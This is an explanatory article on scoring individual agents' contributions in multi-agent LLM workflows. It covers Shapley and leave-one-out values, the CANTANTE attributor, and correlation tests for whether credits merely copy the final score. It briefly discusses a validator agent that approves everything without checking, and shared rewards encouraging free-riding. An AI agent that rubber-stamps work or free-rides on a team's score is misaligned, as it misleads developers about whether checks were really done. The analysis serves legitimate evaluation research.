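# Scoring each agent's contribution to a workflow with a language model, and testing that the scores do not just copy the overall result

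## What a contribution score is, and what it means to copy the result

Many systems built on large language models now divide a task among several models, or several copies of one. For example, one drafts a plan, another does the work, and another checks it. Developers usually score only the final result, so they don't know how much each participant helped or hurt. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is older than language models. A recent approach is to give another language model a record of the work and ask it to score each participant. These scores cost little to produce and look informative, but they may just repeat the final score for every participant.

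For example, a workflow that writes short programs might have three agents. The planner reads the query (say, "merge overlapping time intervals") and sets out an approach. The coder turns the plan into code. The validator reads the code and either approves it or sends it back with a complaint. The final code then runs against tests that none of the agents has seen, and the result is 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.

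Each of the three is an *agent*, a language-model component with its own role and prompt (its standing instructions). The *workflow* is the fixed arrangement by which they pass outputs along. A *run* is one execution of the workflow on one query, and its *trace* is the ordered record of what the agents wrote and did. The hidden tests produce the *global score*. Another model, the *attributor*, reads runs and gives each agent a number for each run. That number is the agent's *credit*, here between -1 (harmful) and +1 (helpful).

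Four invented runs show how little the global score settles.

| Run | Planner | Coder | Validator | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sound plan | correct code | approves | 1 |
| B | sound plan | off-by-one error | approves | 0 |
| C | misreads the query | follows the plan faithfully | approves | 0 |
| D | misreads the query | ignores the plan, writes correct code | approves | 1 |

Runs B and C have the same score, but a developer should work on the coder's prompt after B and the planner's after C. Zehle (2026), in *CANTANTE*, a paper on tuning agents' prompts with such credits, uses almost the same team to argue that faulty code from the coder should not count equally against the planner and the evaluator. Run D is worse, because the score hides a mistake altogether. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, describe the same cancellation in simulated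 teams, where judging one agent's good move and another's bad one together gives no clear result. The validator approves everything and may not be reading the code at all, yet a shared score gives it full credit on A and D. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, warn that training on shared final rewards can encourage this sort of free-riding.

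### Contribution compared with what

A claim like "the coder contributed a lot" has a definite meaning only once we specify the alternative to the coder. The literature uses at least four comparisons: removing the agent, running the same role and prompt on another model, giving the same model a better prompt, or keeping the agent unchanged and asking what would have happened if it had written a different message at a given point in the run.

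Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, fold removal, another model and a better prompt into one definition. The analyst picks a reference state for each agent (nothing, the substitute model, the improved prompt), a rule for weighting the subteams in which the swap takes place, and a metric. A score then exists only relative to those three choices, and in their experiments different swaps do rank the same agents differently. The metric matters as much as the swap. When Lu and colleagues audited a medical team, some agents that raised diagnostic accuracy lowered the team's score for ethical behaviour, so "helpful" had two answers. (Their sign runs the other way from the one here: they measure the effect of *applying* the swap, so removing a useful agent yields a negative number.)

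Even simply removing an agent requires decisions about how the rest of the team runs without it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) replaces the missing agent with a fixed baseline, which may be silence or a frozen reference model. Removing some agents stops the whole system. A common workaround is to give the broken team a score of zero, but Lu and colleagues point out that this can mix up what the agent did for the task with the fact that nothing runs without it. Someone must also decide what the remaining agents receive. If the planner is removed, for example, the coder could receive the bare query or a template with an empty space where the plan should be. For this reason, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that listing which agents are present is not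 enough to define the quantity being measured, because the same subset can behave differently under another order or routing rule.

People easily confuse comparing an agent's message with another it might have written and comparing it with having no agent at all. Suppose that, on a given query, the planner writes a careful plan half the time and a sloppy one half the time. The team passes with probability 0.9 after the careful plan, 0.7 after the sloppy one, and 0.5 with no planner. Its average with the planner is therefore 0.8. Compared with having no planner, the careful plan is worth +0.4 and the sloppy one +0.2. Compared with the planner's average, they are worth +0.1 and -0.1. Both calculations are correct, even though the sloppy plan counts as helpful in the first and harmful in the second.

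The gap is 0.3 for both plans, for a reason that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Trace Is the State*. When later agents read the message, removing it also measures the effect of having the agent present, which shifts every credit at that point by the same constant. More runs do not shrink this shift. It does not change the ranking of the planner's own plans, so removal still works for choosing between two of them. Removal misleads when someone compares the planner's credit with the coder's, which is shifted by a different constant, or takes a positive credit to mean that the plan was good.

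*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, states the general rule that changing the reference action, the way the run is continued or the scorer changes the quantity being measured. Two attributors can therefore give different results because they measure different quantities.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Removal is the comparison with the most developed mathematics. Write $N$ for the full team of $n$ agents and $v(S)$ for the expected global score when only the agents in the subteam $S$ take part, averaged over queries and over the randomness in the models' outputs. The leave-one-out value of agent $i$ is the drop when that agent goes and everyone else stays:

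$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, asks instead what the agent adds on average as the team assembles one member at a time:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big( v(B_\pi + i) - v(B_\pi) \Big)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders in which the agents could join the team, $B_\pi$ is the set of agents that join before $i$ in $\pi$, and $B_\pi + i$ is that set with $i$ added.

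Suppose the programming team's coder alone passes 40% of the time, so $v(C)=0.4$. Adding the planner raises this to $v(PC)=0.6$, adding the validator instead raises it to $v(CV)=0.5$, and adding both raises it to $v(PCV)=0.8$. Any team without a coder produces no code and scores 0.

Leave-one-out is quick to compute. The full team scores 0.8. Without the planner it scores 0.5, so the planner's value is 0.3. Without the validator it scores 0.6, so the validator's value is 0.2. Without the coder it scores 0, so the coder's value is 0.8.

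The planner's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the agents can join. In three orders it joins before the coder and adds nothing. In one it joins the coder alone and adds 0.2. In the other two it completes the team and adds 0.3 each time. The total is 0.8, so the average is about 0.133. The same calculation gives the coder about 0.583 and the validator about 0.083.

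| Agent | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.3 | 0.133 |
| Coder | 0.8 | 0.583 |
| Validator | 0.2 | 0.083 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The leave-one-out column adds up to 1.3, although the team scores only 0.8, because leave-one-out counts joint gains more than once. Of the 0.8, the coder produces 0.4 alone. The planner and coder together produce a further 0.2 that neither produces alone, and the coder and validator together produce a further 0.1. The last 0.1 appears only when all three are present. Leave-one-out credits each agent with the whole of every joint gain it contributes to, since removing any one of the agents involved removes the gain. It therefore counts the two pairwise gains twice and the three-way gain three times, which adds the extra 0.5. The Shapley value instead divides each joint gain equally among the agents that produce it, so the planner gets half of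 the 0.2 and a third of the three-way 0.1.

Which column to use as the contribution depends on what the number is for. A developer deciding whether to switch off the validator needs the 0.2, because that is how much the team's score would drop without it. It doesn't matter to her that the column sums to more than the team's score. Someone dividing a fixed reward among the agents needs the Shapley values. Yang and colleagues explain that these shares sum to the team's score, that agents with equal effects get equal shares, and that an agent that changes nothing gets zero. An agent that makes the team worse gets a negative share. The drawback is that Shapley values average over teams nobody would deploy. Here, the planner gets no credit in half of the joining orders because a plan without code fails the tests.

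Leave-one-out undervalues redundant agents. If a team has two interchangeable coders, either of which could do the job, each has a leave-one-out value of zero. A developer who deleted both because of those scores would be left with no program. Shapley would divide the credit between them, but it requires running many more teams. For ten agents, leave-one-out uses 11 different teams and an exact Shapley calculation uses 1,024, each run many times.

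An attributor's credits need not satisfy either formula. Zehle does not require the credits to add up to the global score, so a total that differs from it does not by itself show that the attributor is faulty. Both formulas also describe an agent's average effect over many runs, whereas an attributor scores one agent in one run. The planner's 0.3 describes the role on average and does not measure the planner's contribution in run C, where it was the reason the team failed.

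### Echoing

The particular worry with a language-model attributor is that it looks at the global score, forms a view of the run as a whole and writes that view down once per agent. Zehle calls this echoing the system score. An exact definition helps, because the loose one lets too much through. Let $G$ be the global score, $\tau$ the trace and $c$ the list of credits. The attributor is echoing if

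$$P(c \mid G, \tau) = P(c \mid G)$$

In other words, among runs with the same global score, the credits do not vary with what the agents did. The simplest case is the identity attributor, a control that gives every agent the global score as its credit. But the definition does not require agents to receive equal credits. The table below compares three attributors on the runs above, with credits in the order planner, coder, validator. The last column shows the credits a careful reader might assign by comparing each agent's output with what a competent agent would have written at that point.

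| Run | Score | Identity attributor | Echo with role weights | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0 |
| B | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | -0.3, -0.8, -0.2 | 0.2, -0.9, -0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | -0.3, -0.8, -0.2 | -0.9, -0.1, -0.4 |
| D | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 | -0.6, 0.9, 0 |

The middle attributor is the awkward one. Its credits differ between agents and respect the importance of the roles; on passing runs they even equal the leave-one-out values. They are still an echo, because B and C receive identical credits and so do A and D. Someone who looked only at whether the three numbers differ would clear it. (An attributor that returned 0.5 for everybody on every run also meets the equation, in a trivial way, since it ignores the score as well.)

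Most real attributors will base their credits partly on the workflow's overall score and partly on the trace. A credit might depend 90% on the score and 10% on the trace, and whether that is good enough depends on how the developer plans to use it.

Credits can reasonably depend on the global score, because the score is evidence about the agents' work. If the hidden tests fail, at least one agent probably made a mistake, and an attributor that ignored the failure would discard information. Under some definitions the dependence is unavoidable. For example, an agent's credit on one run can be defined as the score minus the score the run would have had without that agent, with both scores between 0 and 1. This difference cannot be negative on a run that scored 1 or positive on a run that scored 0. Even a perfect attributor using that definition would produce credits that rise and fall with the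 global score, so this should not count against it.

Credits should be judged by how much they add once the overall score is known. Suppose that 60% of failed runs go wrong because of the coder, 30% because of the planner and 10% because of the validator. An attributor that blames the coder for every failure will be right 60% of the time without reading the trace, so 60% is the baseline to beat. Passing runs have the same problem. Zhang observes that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution. For example, the validator that approves everything was right on A and D.

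### Three other ways for credits to go wrong

Echoing is easy to confuse with other faults, and the remedies differ.

Some attributors are just noisy. One might score the coder 0.7 on the first reading of a trace and 0.1 on the second. Averaging over repeated readings reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct scores that copy the overall result, since those may be the same on every reading.

An attributor can also be biased, meaning that its credits depend on the trace but follow position, length or a confident tone instead of contribution. A biased attributor can pass any test that checks only whether its credits depend on the trace, so ruling out an echo does not show that the credits are right. It can also be hard to tell whether the attributor is the source of a bias. In one of Zehle's workflows, three executor agents do the same job in parallel and a fourth agent merges their answers.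 The credits followed the global score more closely for the executors that came later in the list. Zehle's explanation is that the merging agent gives more weight to whatever it reads last. If so, the later executors did have more influence and the credits reflected it. But the same pattern would be an error if the attributor itself favoured later entries, and the pattern alone does not show which is the case.

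Finally, a credit can accurately measure the wrong quantity. The sloppy plan that earns +0.2 compared with having no plan is an example, if the developer wanted to know which plan to keep. Jiang and colleagues trace which agents' content ends up supporting the final output, and they find cases where an agent contributes little of that content but would do great damage if it failed. Such an agent would rank low if credit were given for content and high if it were given for potential damage. Better models and more runs will not solve this problem, because somebody has to decide what the credit should measure.

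### Where the problem comes from

Giving every agent the global score is an old idea. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error from a common reward, call it a team game. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2003) showed that it gives agents the right incentive, since whatever raises an agent's reward also raises the team's. But each agent has to detect its own effect among everyone else's, and this gets harder as the team grows. If every agent independently adds or subtracts one point, an agent's own choice changes the score by two, while the others' choices produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 in a team of three and about 10 in a team of a hundred.

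The early remedy was the difference reward, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without the agent. Wolpert and Tumer had proposed a version in 1999, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They called it "wonderful life utility", and it measures how the world's score would change if the agent had never existed. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had twenty agents each choose a bin for one item, aiming to fill as few bins as possible. With the difference reward, 72% of runs finished within one bin of the best value, compared with none in the team game.

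Difference rewards require replaying the situation with a default action in place of the agent's own, and that default is often hard to choose. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) removed the need for both the replay and the default action. They trained a network, called a critic, to predict the team's return. They then took the critic's prediction for the agent's actual action and subtracted its average prediction over the actions the agent could have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. This average, called a counterfactual baseline, is the forerunner of comparing an agent's message with another message.

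In 2025, researchers began using language models to do the critic's job. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Nagpal, Dong and colleagues (2025) observed that people who inspect agents' behaviour by hand often assign credit better than existing algorithms do, so they had a language model split the team's reward into a number for each agent. Lin and colleagues had a language model rank situations from each agent's point of view in turn. The agents in both papers were small trained networks in simulated worlds. By 2026 the agents were language models too, and their traces were long stretches of prose and code. Another language model can read these traces, but interpreting them correctly is harder. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a benchmark called Who&When, in which a language-model judge tries to find the step at which a team's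 run went wrong. The baseline judges named the right step about 14% of the time.

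## How to build a language-model attributor

To build an attributor, a developer writes instructions for a language model, adds material from one or more runs, and extracts the credits from its reply. She must choose what material to include, how many runs the model sees at once, what scale it scores on, and how to combine its answers. These choices affect how easily the model can copy the global score, and some make copying impossible. The main example here is Zehle's CANTANTE, from May 2026.

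### What the attributor reads

An attributor that is given only the final output, its score and the agents' names can do little more than give every agent the same number or estimate scores from their roles, like the role-weighted echo described earlier. It therefore also needs at least some of what each agent wrote.

Zehle's attributor receives the query and, for every run, the global score and one output per agent. It does not receive the agents' prompts, so it cannot reward a prompt for merely sounding sensible. One output per agent omits much of the full trace. Suppose the validator rejects the coder's program twice and accepts the third version. An attributor given only each agent's last output would receive good code and an approval, just as it would if the coder had got everything right the first time, so it would miss the two bugs that the validator caught.

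The full trace is longer, though, and may not fit in the attributor's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Zehle set this window to 4,096 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. In one workflow, four agents solve school mathematics problems and may write up to 512 tokens each, so three runs could reach 6,144 tokens before adding the attributor's instructions. Most were probably shorter, but Zehle warns that traces from larger teams may overflow the window or bury the important detail. None of the experiments had more than four agents.

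The developer must also decide whether to show the attributor the global score. Hiding the score prevents the attributor from copying it directly. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) computes each role's credit from the agents' messages, without using the final score. But a model that can solve the problem itself can still work out whether the team's answer is right, and may then give every agent that same verdict.

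Hiding the score also removes evidence. In run B of the earlier example, an attributor that missed the off-by-one error and was not told that the tests had failed would rate the coder highly. Zehle shows the score and describes it in the instructions as the reward signal for attribution. Showing the score makes sense when it comes from something the model cannot easily work out alone, such as running code, but the developer then has to check whether the attributor is copying it.

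### One run or several

In absolute scoring, the attributor judges each run by itself. Li, Song and colleagues do this for teams that talk in rounds. In each round $t$, one language-model critic rates agent $i$'s message with a number $q_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1. A judge that sees all the messages of the round then rates the agent's contribution to the group's reasoning, $p_{i,t}$, on the same scale. The agent's credit is the average over $R$ rounds of a mixture of the two, with $\lambda$ setting the balance:

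$$C_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R}\big(\lambda\, q_{i,t} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{i,t}\big)$$

The method then rewrites the prompts of the roles with the lowest credits. This means comparing credits across roles, but the judge may be stricter with some roles than with others. If it typically gives good plans 0.8 and good criticism 0.6, the method will keep rewriting the critic's prompt although nothing is wrong with it. A developer can avoid this by comparing credits only within a role, where a constant bias cancels out, as it does when two plans by the same planner are scored by removal.

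Contrastive attribution gives the model several runs of the same query together. The runs serve as partial baselines for each other, because they show how the same team performed with a different plan. If two runs have the same plan but different code, and only one passes, the code is the most likely cause.

Real groups are rarely that tidy. Zehle changes every agent's prompt from one configuration to the next, so the plan, the code and the validation may all differ. Consider three runs of a three-agent team, and suppose that each agent's effect simply adds to the score. The runs supply two score differences, but there are six unknown effects, two for each agent. The scores alone cannot settle who was responsible, and the attributor has to get the rest from reading what the agents wrote. (With groups of two there is a single difference to work from, and Zehle found that results collapsed.)

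Zehle's attributor is "contrastive" only in its input. It gives every agent in every run an absolute grade, and a file list in Zehle's code repository labels the module "Absolute attributer". The instructions do not require it to rank the three coders in a group or to make their credits average zero. It may give all three 1.0, and the comparison then provides no information about which coder prompt to keep.

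### The scale, and credits that must add up

On a scale from -1 to +1, zero marks the point between harm and help. On a scale from 0 to 1, a credit of 0.4 could mean that an agent did some harm or that it did a little good. Some designs do not ask the model for numbers. In *LangMARL* (2026), a central critic reads the complete trajectory and writes each agent's credit as text, which can explain what went wrong. However, a developer cannot average fifty passages of text, so another model has to condense them. Lin and colleagues ask the model only for rankings, and then train a reward function for each agent to agree with them. The model does not need to use a scale consistently to rank two situations, and they report that the method tolerates ranking errors well enough to work with smaller language models.

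The designer also chooses whether the credits must add up to the global score. This requirement does not stop an attributor from copying the global score. In a three-agent team, the attributor could meet it by giving each agent a third of the score without reading any of their work. The requirement can also force strange credits on failed runs. If the global score is 0 and the coder gets -0.9 for a bug, the attributor must give the planner and validator a combined +0.9, even if the validator approved the bug.

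Yang and colleagues worked out the most detailed scheme of this kind, and they treat successful and failed runs differently because of that problem. For a successful run they use Shapley values. To find the score of a smaller team, they replay the original trace up to the missing agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write afresh, while the fixed baseline stands in for the missing one. A language model enters only afterwards, to divide each agent's share among its messages. It labels a message +1 if the message pushes in the direction of the agent's overall effect, -1 if it pulls the other way, and 0 if it does neither. If agent $i$ has Shapley value $\phi_i$ and wrote $k_i$ messages whose labels $s_{i,t}$ average $\bar{s}_i$, message $t$ receives

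$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i\left(\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s}_i)\right)$$

where $\lambda$, at most one half, controls how much the labels matter. For example, suppose a planner's share is 0.3 and it wrote three messages with the labels +1, 0 and -1. With $\lambda = 0.25$ they receive 0.175, 0.1 and 0.025, which add up to 0.3 again. A bad label can move credit between the planner's messages but cannot change the planner's total. The language model therefore has no opportunity to copy the team's score into the agents' credits, since the reruns fix those. The reruns are also the expensive part.

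For a failed run, Yang and colleagues look for the first message that put the run off course instead of using Shapley values. A judge reads the trace from the start up to some point and decides whether the task is still on track. A binary search over that point finds where the verdict changes. Later messages that try to fix the error can still earn credit.

These two ideas fit together badly. A binary search finds the first error only if the verdict never returns to "on track" after an error, but a successful repair returns it to "on track". Suppose that in a trace of eight messages, message 2 introduces an error, message 4 repairs it and message 6 introduces another. The search checks the trace up to message 4, finds it on track, looks only at later messages and settles on message 6. That may be the more useful answer, since the earlier error had already been repaired, but it is not the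 first error as Yang and colleagues define it. The paper has no experiments to show how often this happens, even in a revision that cites work from 2026, and Yang and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual.

### CANTANTE step by step

Zehle's method gives each agent its own prompt optimiser, a program that proposes prompts and improves them using the numbers it receives. The default optimiser is CAPO, an evolutionary method from earlier work by Zehle and others. It uses a language model to combine and alter the more successful prompts.

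1. Each optimiser proposes $K$ candidate prompts for its agent. By default $K$ is 9.
2. The method lines the candidates up into $K$ configurations. Configuration 1 contains every agent's candidate number 1, configuration 2 every agent's candidate number 2, and so on.
3. The team runs each query once under each configuration, and the benchmark scores every run.
4. For each query, the method splits the nine runs at random into groups of three. The attributor reads one group at a time and returns a credit between -1 and +1 for each agent in each run.
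5. The method averages each candidate's credits over the queries and passes the averages to that agent's optimiser, which uses them to propose the next set.

Write $c_{q,a,i}$ for the credit that agent $a$ received on query $q$ under configuration $i$, and $Q$ for the set of queries. The number that reaches the optimiser is

$$r_{a,i} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} c_{q,a,i}$$

With three agents and ten queries, an iteration needs 90 runs and 30 calls to the attributor. These calls return 270 credits, which the formula reduces to 27 averages, one for each candidate prompt.

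Lining up the candidates saves a great deal of computing, because three agents with nine candidates each could form 729 teams and the method runs only nine. But it also means that each candidate has the same teammates throughout an iteration. If the planner's candidate 4 is teamed with a terrible coder prompt, it will fail on query after query. Averaging the global scores won't reveal that the planner prompt was fine, because both prompts get the same score on every run. The method therefore depends on the attributor noticing good plans in failed runs. An attributor that echoes the global score would do more damage here than in a design that gave each candidate several sets of teammates.

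The random grouping addresses a smaller problem, which is that a candidate's score depends on the others in its group. A middling piece of code might receive 0.7 beside two bad ones and 0.1 beside two excellent ones. If the groups stayed fixed, some candidates would be compared with weak ones on every query. The method draws new groups for each query, so any two configurations are grouped together on about a quarter of the queries, and the advantage tends to even out.

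Averaging also reduces random error, though slowly. Suppose a single credit typically differs from a prompt's true average by 0.6, which is plausible on a scale that spans 2 points. The typical error in the difference between two prompts is then about 0.27 after ten queries and about 0.12 after fifty, so an optimiser could easily choose the wrong prompt when the true averages differ by 0.1.

### The published prompt

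Zehle prints the attributor's instructions in full. Under them, the model must compare the runs, describe the differences in behaviour that led to different scores, and only then write the credits. The factors it must consider include whether an agent's output helped later agents and whether the agent passed on, corrected or ignored an error. One guideline is meant to stop the model from copying the overall result into the credits: "Identical predictions or system scores do not imply identical contributions". The instructions also include a worked example, and language models often follow an example more closely than a rule.

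In the example, a planner, a formatter and a critic answer the question of which number, doubled and then increased by 3, gives 11.

| What happened | Global score | Planner | Formatter | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan, answer "4" | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Planner guesses, answer "5" | 0 | -1.0 | 1.0 | -0.8 |
| Correct plan, answer "x = 4" | 0 | 1.0 | -1.0 | 0.9 |

The two failed runs are useful examples because they have the same overall score but very different credits, which an attributor that only copied the overall score could not produce. The formatter gets full credit for presenting the answer neatly, even though another agent got the answer wrong.

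In the successful run, every agent gets 1.0, the same score the identity attributor would give. Zehle justifies this by saying that all three agents did their jobs without error, which is fair if credit means doing one's job. But the critic approved the answer in all three runs, including the wrong "5", much like the validator in the earlier example. The example has no successful run in which one agent made a mistake and another corrected it. A model that imitates the example closely could learn to distinguish between agents when the team fails but give every agent 1.0 when it succeeds.

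That habit would matter more as the team improved. If each configuration solves 82% of the queries, all three runs in a group succeed about 55% of the time when the queries are equally hard, and more often when some are easier than others. An attributor with this habit would return only scores of 1.0 for those groups, so the optimisers would learn only from the other groups.

The explanation of the badly formatted answer also contains an error. It gives 0.4 as a reasonable score because the reasoning and the value are correct, but the input lists the global score as 0.0. The error probably comes from an earlier draft in which the run had scored 0.4. It could lead a model to replace the recorded score with its own assessment. This might reduce copying, but it would also make the attributor lenient about faults that lose all credit, such as a right answer in the wrong form on the mathematics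 benchmark. The error may have no effect, though, because the formatter still receives -1.0 in the example.

Zehle tried a different attribution prompt on the mathematics workflow. The tuned team solved 84.6% of the test problems, compared with 84.0% with the original prompt. This difference is well within the variation between repetitions, so the final accuracy does not seem to depend on the exact wording. The two prompts may still have assigned different credits, and both may have assigned poor ones on successful runs.

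### Results and cost

Zehle tested the method on three workflows. For MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the workflow loops through a planner, a coder and a validator, and allows up to three repairs. The validator can use one of each task's three tests, and the other two stay hidden for scoring. For GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, three executors work in parallel and another agent merges their outputs. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, one agent retrieves passages, another extracts facts, a third writes the answer and a fourth checks it for invented claims.

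Zehle compared the method with GEPA and MIPROv2, two established prompt optimisers, and gave every method the same budget of 10 million tokens. Zehle repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which changed the sample of queries and the starting prompts. Each run used 300 queries for tuning and 500 others for testing.

| Benchmark | CANTANTE | Best other optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 41.9% | 23.0% |
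| GSM8K | 82.3% | 69.8% |
| HotpotQA | 11.9% | 14.2% |

The gains on MBPP and GSM8K are large. The MBPP team started from a very low level, and with one of the seeds its initial prompts solved only 7% of the test tasks. At that rate, at least 80% of groups early in tuning would contain three failures, with no difference in score to explain, so the attributor would have had to rely on the agents' outputs. On HotpotQA, the method did slightly worse than the best alternative, though by less than one standard deviation, and its tuned prompts used nearly twice as many tokens per question as the initial ones (2,280 compared with 1,170).

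These results do not show how much the credits contributed, because the competing methods also generate and select prompts differently. Zehle ran a fairer comparison on GSM8K, keeping CANTANTE's optimiser but replacing its attributor with the identity attributor, which copies the overall score to every agent. The copied scores did worse.

The experiments used three open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B was the default attributor and also rewrote the prompts. Using Qwen3-Next-80B for both jobs instead changed the GSM8K result by only 0.2 percentage points. The agents apparently ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smallest of the three. If so, no experiment used an attributor weaker than the agents it scored, and Zehle expects credits from a weaker attributor to become unreliable.

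Attribution and prompt rewriting together used 20% to 26% of the 10 million tokens, and running the teams used the rest. GEPA used a similar share, 23% to 25%, for its own language-model calls, while MIPROv2 used less than 1%. The extra calls are therefore manageable for a small team, although they leave the optimiser fewer tokens for trying more prompts.

### Critics, written formulas and changing one agent at a time

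LLM-MCA, a reward-splitting method by Nagpal and colleagues, uses a language model as a central critic and trains the agents' networks on the credits it assigns. The critic splits the reward at every time step, so the agents get far more feedback than from a single score at the end. Nagpal and colleagues report much better results than earlier methods on a foraging game, a simulated warehouse and a space-themed task with collision penalties. The method may not carry over to teams that exchange pages of prose, because events in these simulated worlds are often easy to trace to an agent. In the foraging game, for example, one can see who picked up the food. In a variant called LLM-TACA, the critic also gives each agent an intermediate goal, so if a team improves under that variant, the improvement may come from the goals rather than the credits.

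Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, use the language model only once, before training begins, to write the credit formula as computer code. Each agent $i$ has a network that estimates the value $Q_i$ of its own action. The code combines these estimates into a value for the team:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i + b(s)$$

$s$ is the state of the simulated world, and the language model determines how the weights $w_i$ and the extra term $b$ depend on it. When training corrects the team's estimate, agent $i$ receives a correction proportional to $w_i(s)$, so the weight acts as the agent's credit. In a foraging game, for example, the code might give more weight to an agent standing next to the food.

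One language model writes several versions of the code. The system runs each version once and sends any error message back for correction, and then another language model picks the version that seems to fit the task best. This design cannot copy the outcome into the weights, because the model writes the code before anyone plays the game. A developer can also read the finished formula. But the second model chooses without measurements of how well each version performs, so it could pick a plausible formula that misjudges the game. The design also needs an environment that a program can describe in numbers, and there is no obvious formula for the quality of a plan written in English.

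A design for language-model teams comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*. It changes one agent's prompt at a time, keeps the others fixed and runs the team with the old and the new prompt. An evaluator model then makes three kinds of comparison, none of which needs a known correct answer. Let $L$ be the share of queries on which it prefers the agent's new output, $D$ the average share of the next agents whose outputs improved, and $F$ the share on which it prefers the final answer. The new prompt's score is

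$$R = 0.4\,L + 0.4\,D + 0.2\,F$$

If a new planner prompt gives better plans on 8 queries out of 10, better code on 6 and better final programs on 5, its score is 0.32 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.66. A judge that scored only the plans would have given it 0.8. Queries on which the plan improved but the code or the final program did not are especially useful, and Wang and colleagues show them to the model that writes the next prompts.

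The formula uses the final result directly, but the score does not just copy it. Only the planner's prompt has changed, so a change in the final program is evidence about the planner. In CANTANTE, the same change could have come from any of the agents. The drawback is that Wang and colleagues have to work through the agents in turn, testing each new prompt against the current versions of the others. When those versions change, the old scores go out of date, and they discard them.

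They tested the method on six benchmarks, with agents based on the small model Qwen3-8B and with Gemini 2.5 Pro as evaluator. The method raised the average for a team working in sequence from 65.3% to 70.4%. With only the local comparison $L$, the average reached 67.8%, so looking further down the chain accounted for about half of the gain. Their best results came from giving the final answer less weight than the other two terms. The results also depended on the evaluator's quality, and the average was 67.7% when Qwen3-8B both wrote and judged the prompts. All three terms depend on the evaluator's preferences, so if it favours long or confident answers, it can favour them at every stage of the workflow.

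## Correlating the credits with the global score

The simplest check on an attributor uses only the credits and the global scores, which its developer already has. If the attributor copies the score, every agent's credits will rise and fall with it. For each agent, the developer can measure the correlation between its credits and the global scores of the same runs. Zehle did this for CANTANTE and concluded that its attributor does not merely copy the score, but the numbers support a weaker conclusion.

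The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the gaps between values. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the values' ranks, with tied values given the average of the ranks they share. The result is 1 if the lists have the same order, -1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. Ignoring the gaps suits credits because we don't know whether an attributor's step from 0.2 to 0.4 represents the same difference in contribution as its step from 0.7 to 0.9.

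In the four programming runs A to D, the careful reader gave the planner credits of 0.3, 0.2, -0.9 and -0.6, and the global scores were 1, 0, 0 and 1. Ranked from lowest to highest, the credits are 4, 3, 1 and 2. Ranked by global score, the two passing runs tie at 3.5 and the two failing runs tie at 1.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.89 for the coder and 1 for the validator. For the identity attributor and the echo with role weights, the correlation is 1 for all three agents.

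The validator approved every program, so it was wrong exactly when the program failed. A careful reader has good reason to mark it down on those runs and no others, so the careful reader's perfect correlation for the validator is not a sign of copying.

### Within a query or across queries

Real data contain many queries, and there is more than one way to combine them. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, set out two for a similar problem, checking automatic scores for summaries against human ratings. Applied to credits, with $c_{q,a,i}$ for agent $a$'s credit on query $q$ under configuration $i$ and $G_{q,i}$ for the global score, they are

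$$\rho_a^{\text{config}} = \mathrm{Corr}_i\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_q c_{q,a,i},\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_q G_{q,i}\Big)$$

$$\rho_a^{\text{query}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_q \mathrm{Corr}_i\big(c_{q,a,i},\ G_{q,i}\big)$$

The first formula averages over queries and then correlates the averages across configurations. The second correlates within each query and then averages the correlations. A third option is to pool all the runs into one list. This is the simplest to code, but its result is the easiest to misinterpret.

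Suppose an easy query passes under nine of ten configurations and a hard query passes under only one of ten. An attributor gives the planner 0.8 on every run of the easy query and 0.2 on every run of the hard one. Pooled over the twenty runs, the correlation between the planner's credit and the pass/fail result is 0.8, but this reflects only the difference in difficulty between the queries. Within each query the credit never changes, so it cannot help to choose between two planner prompts.

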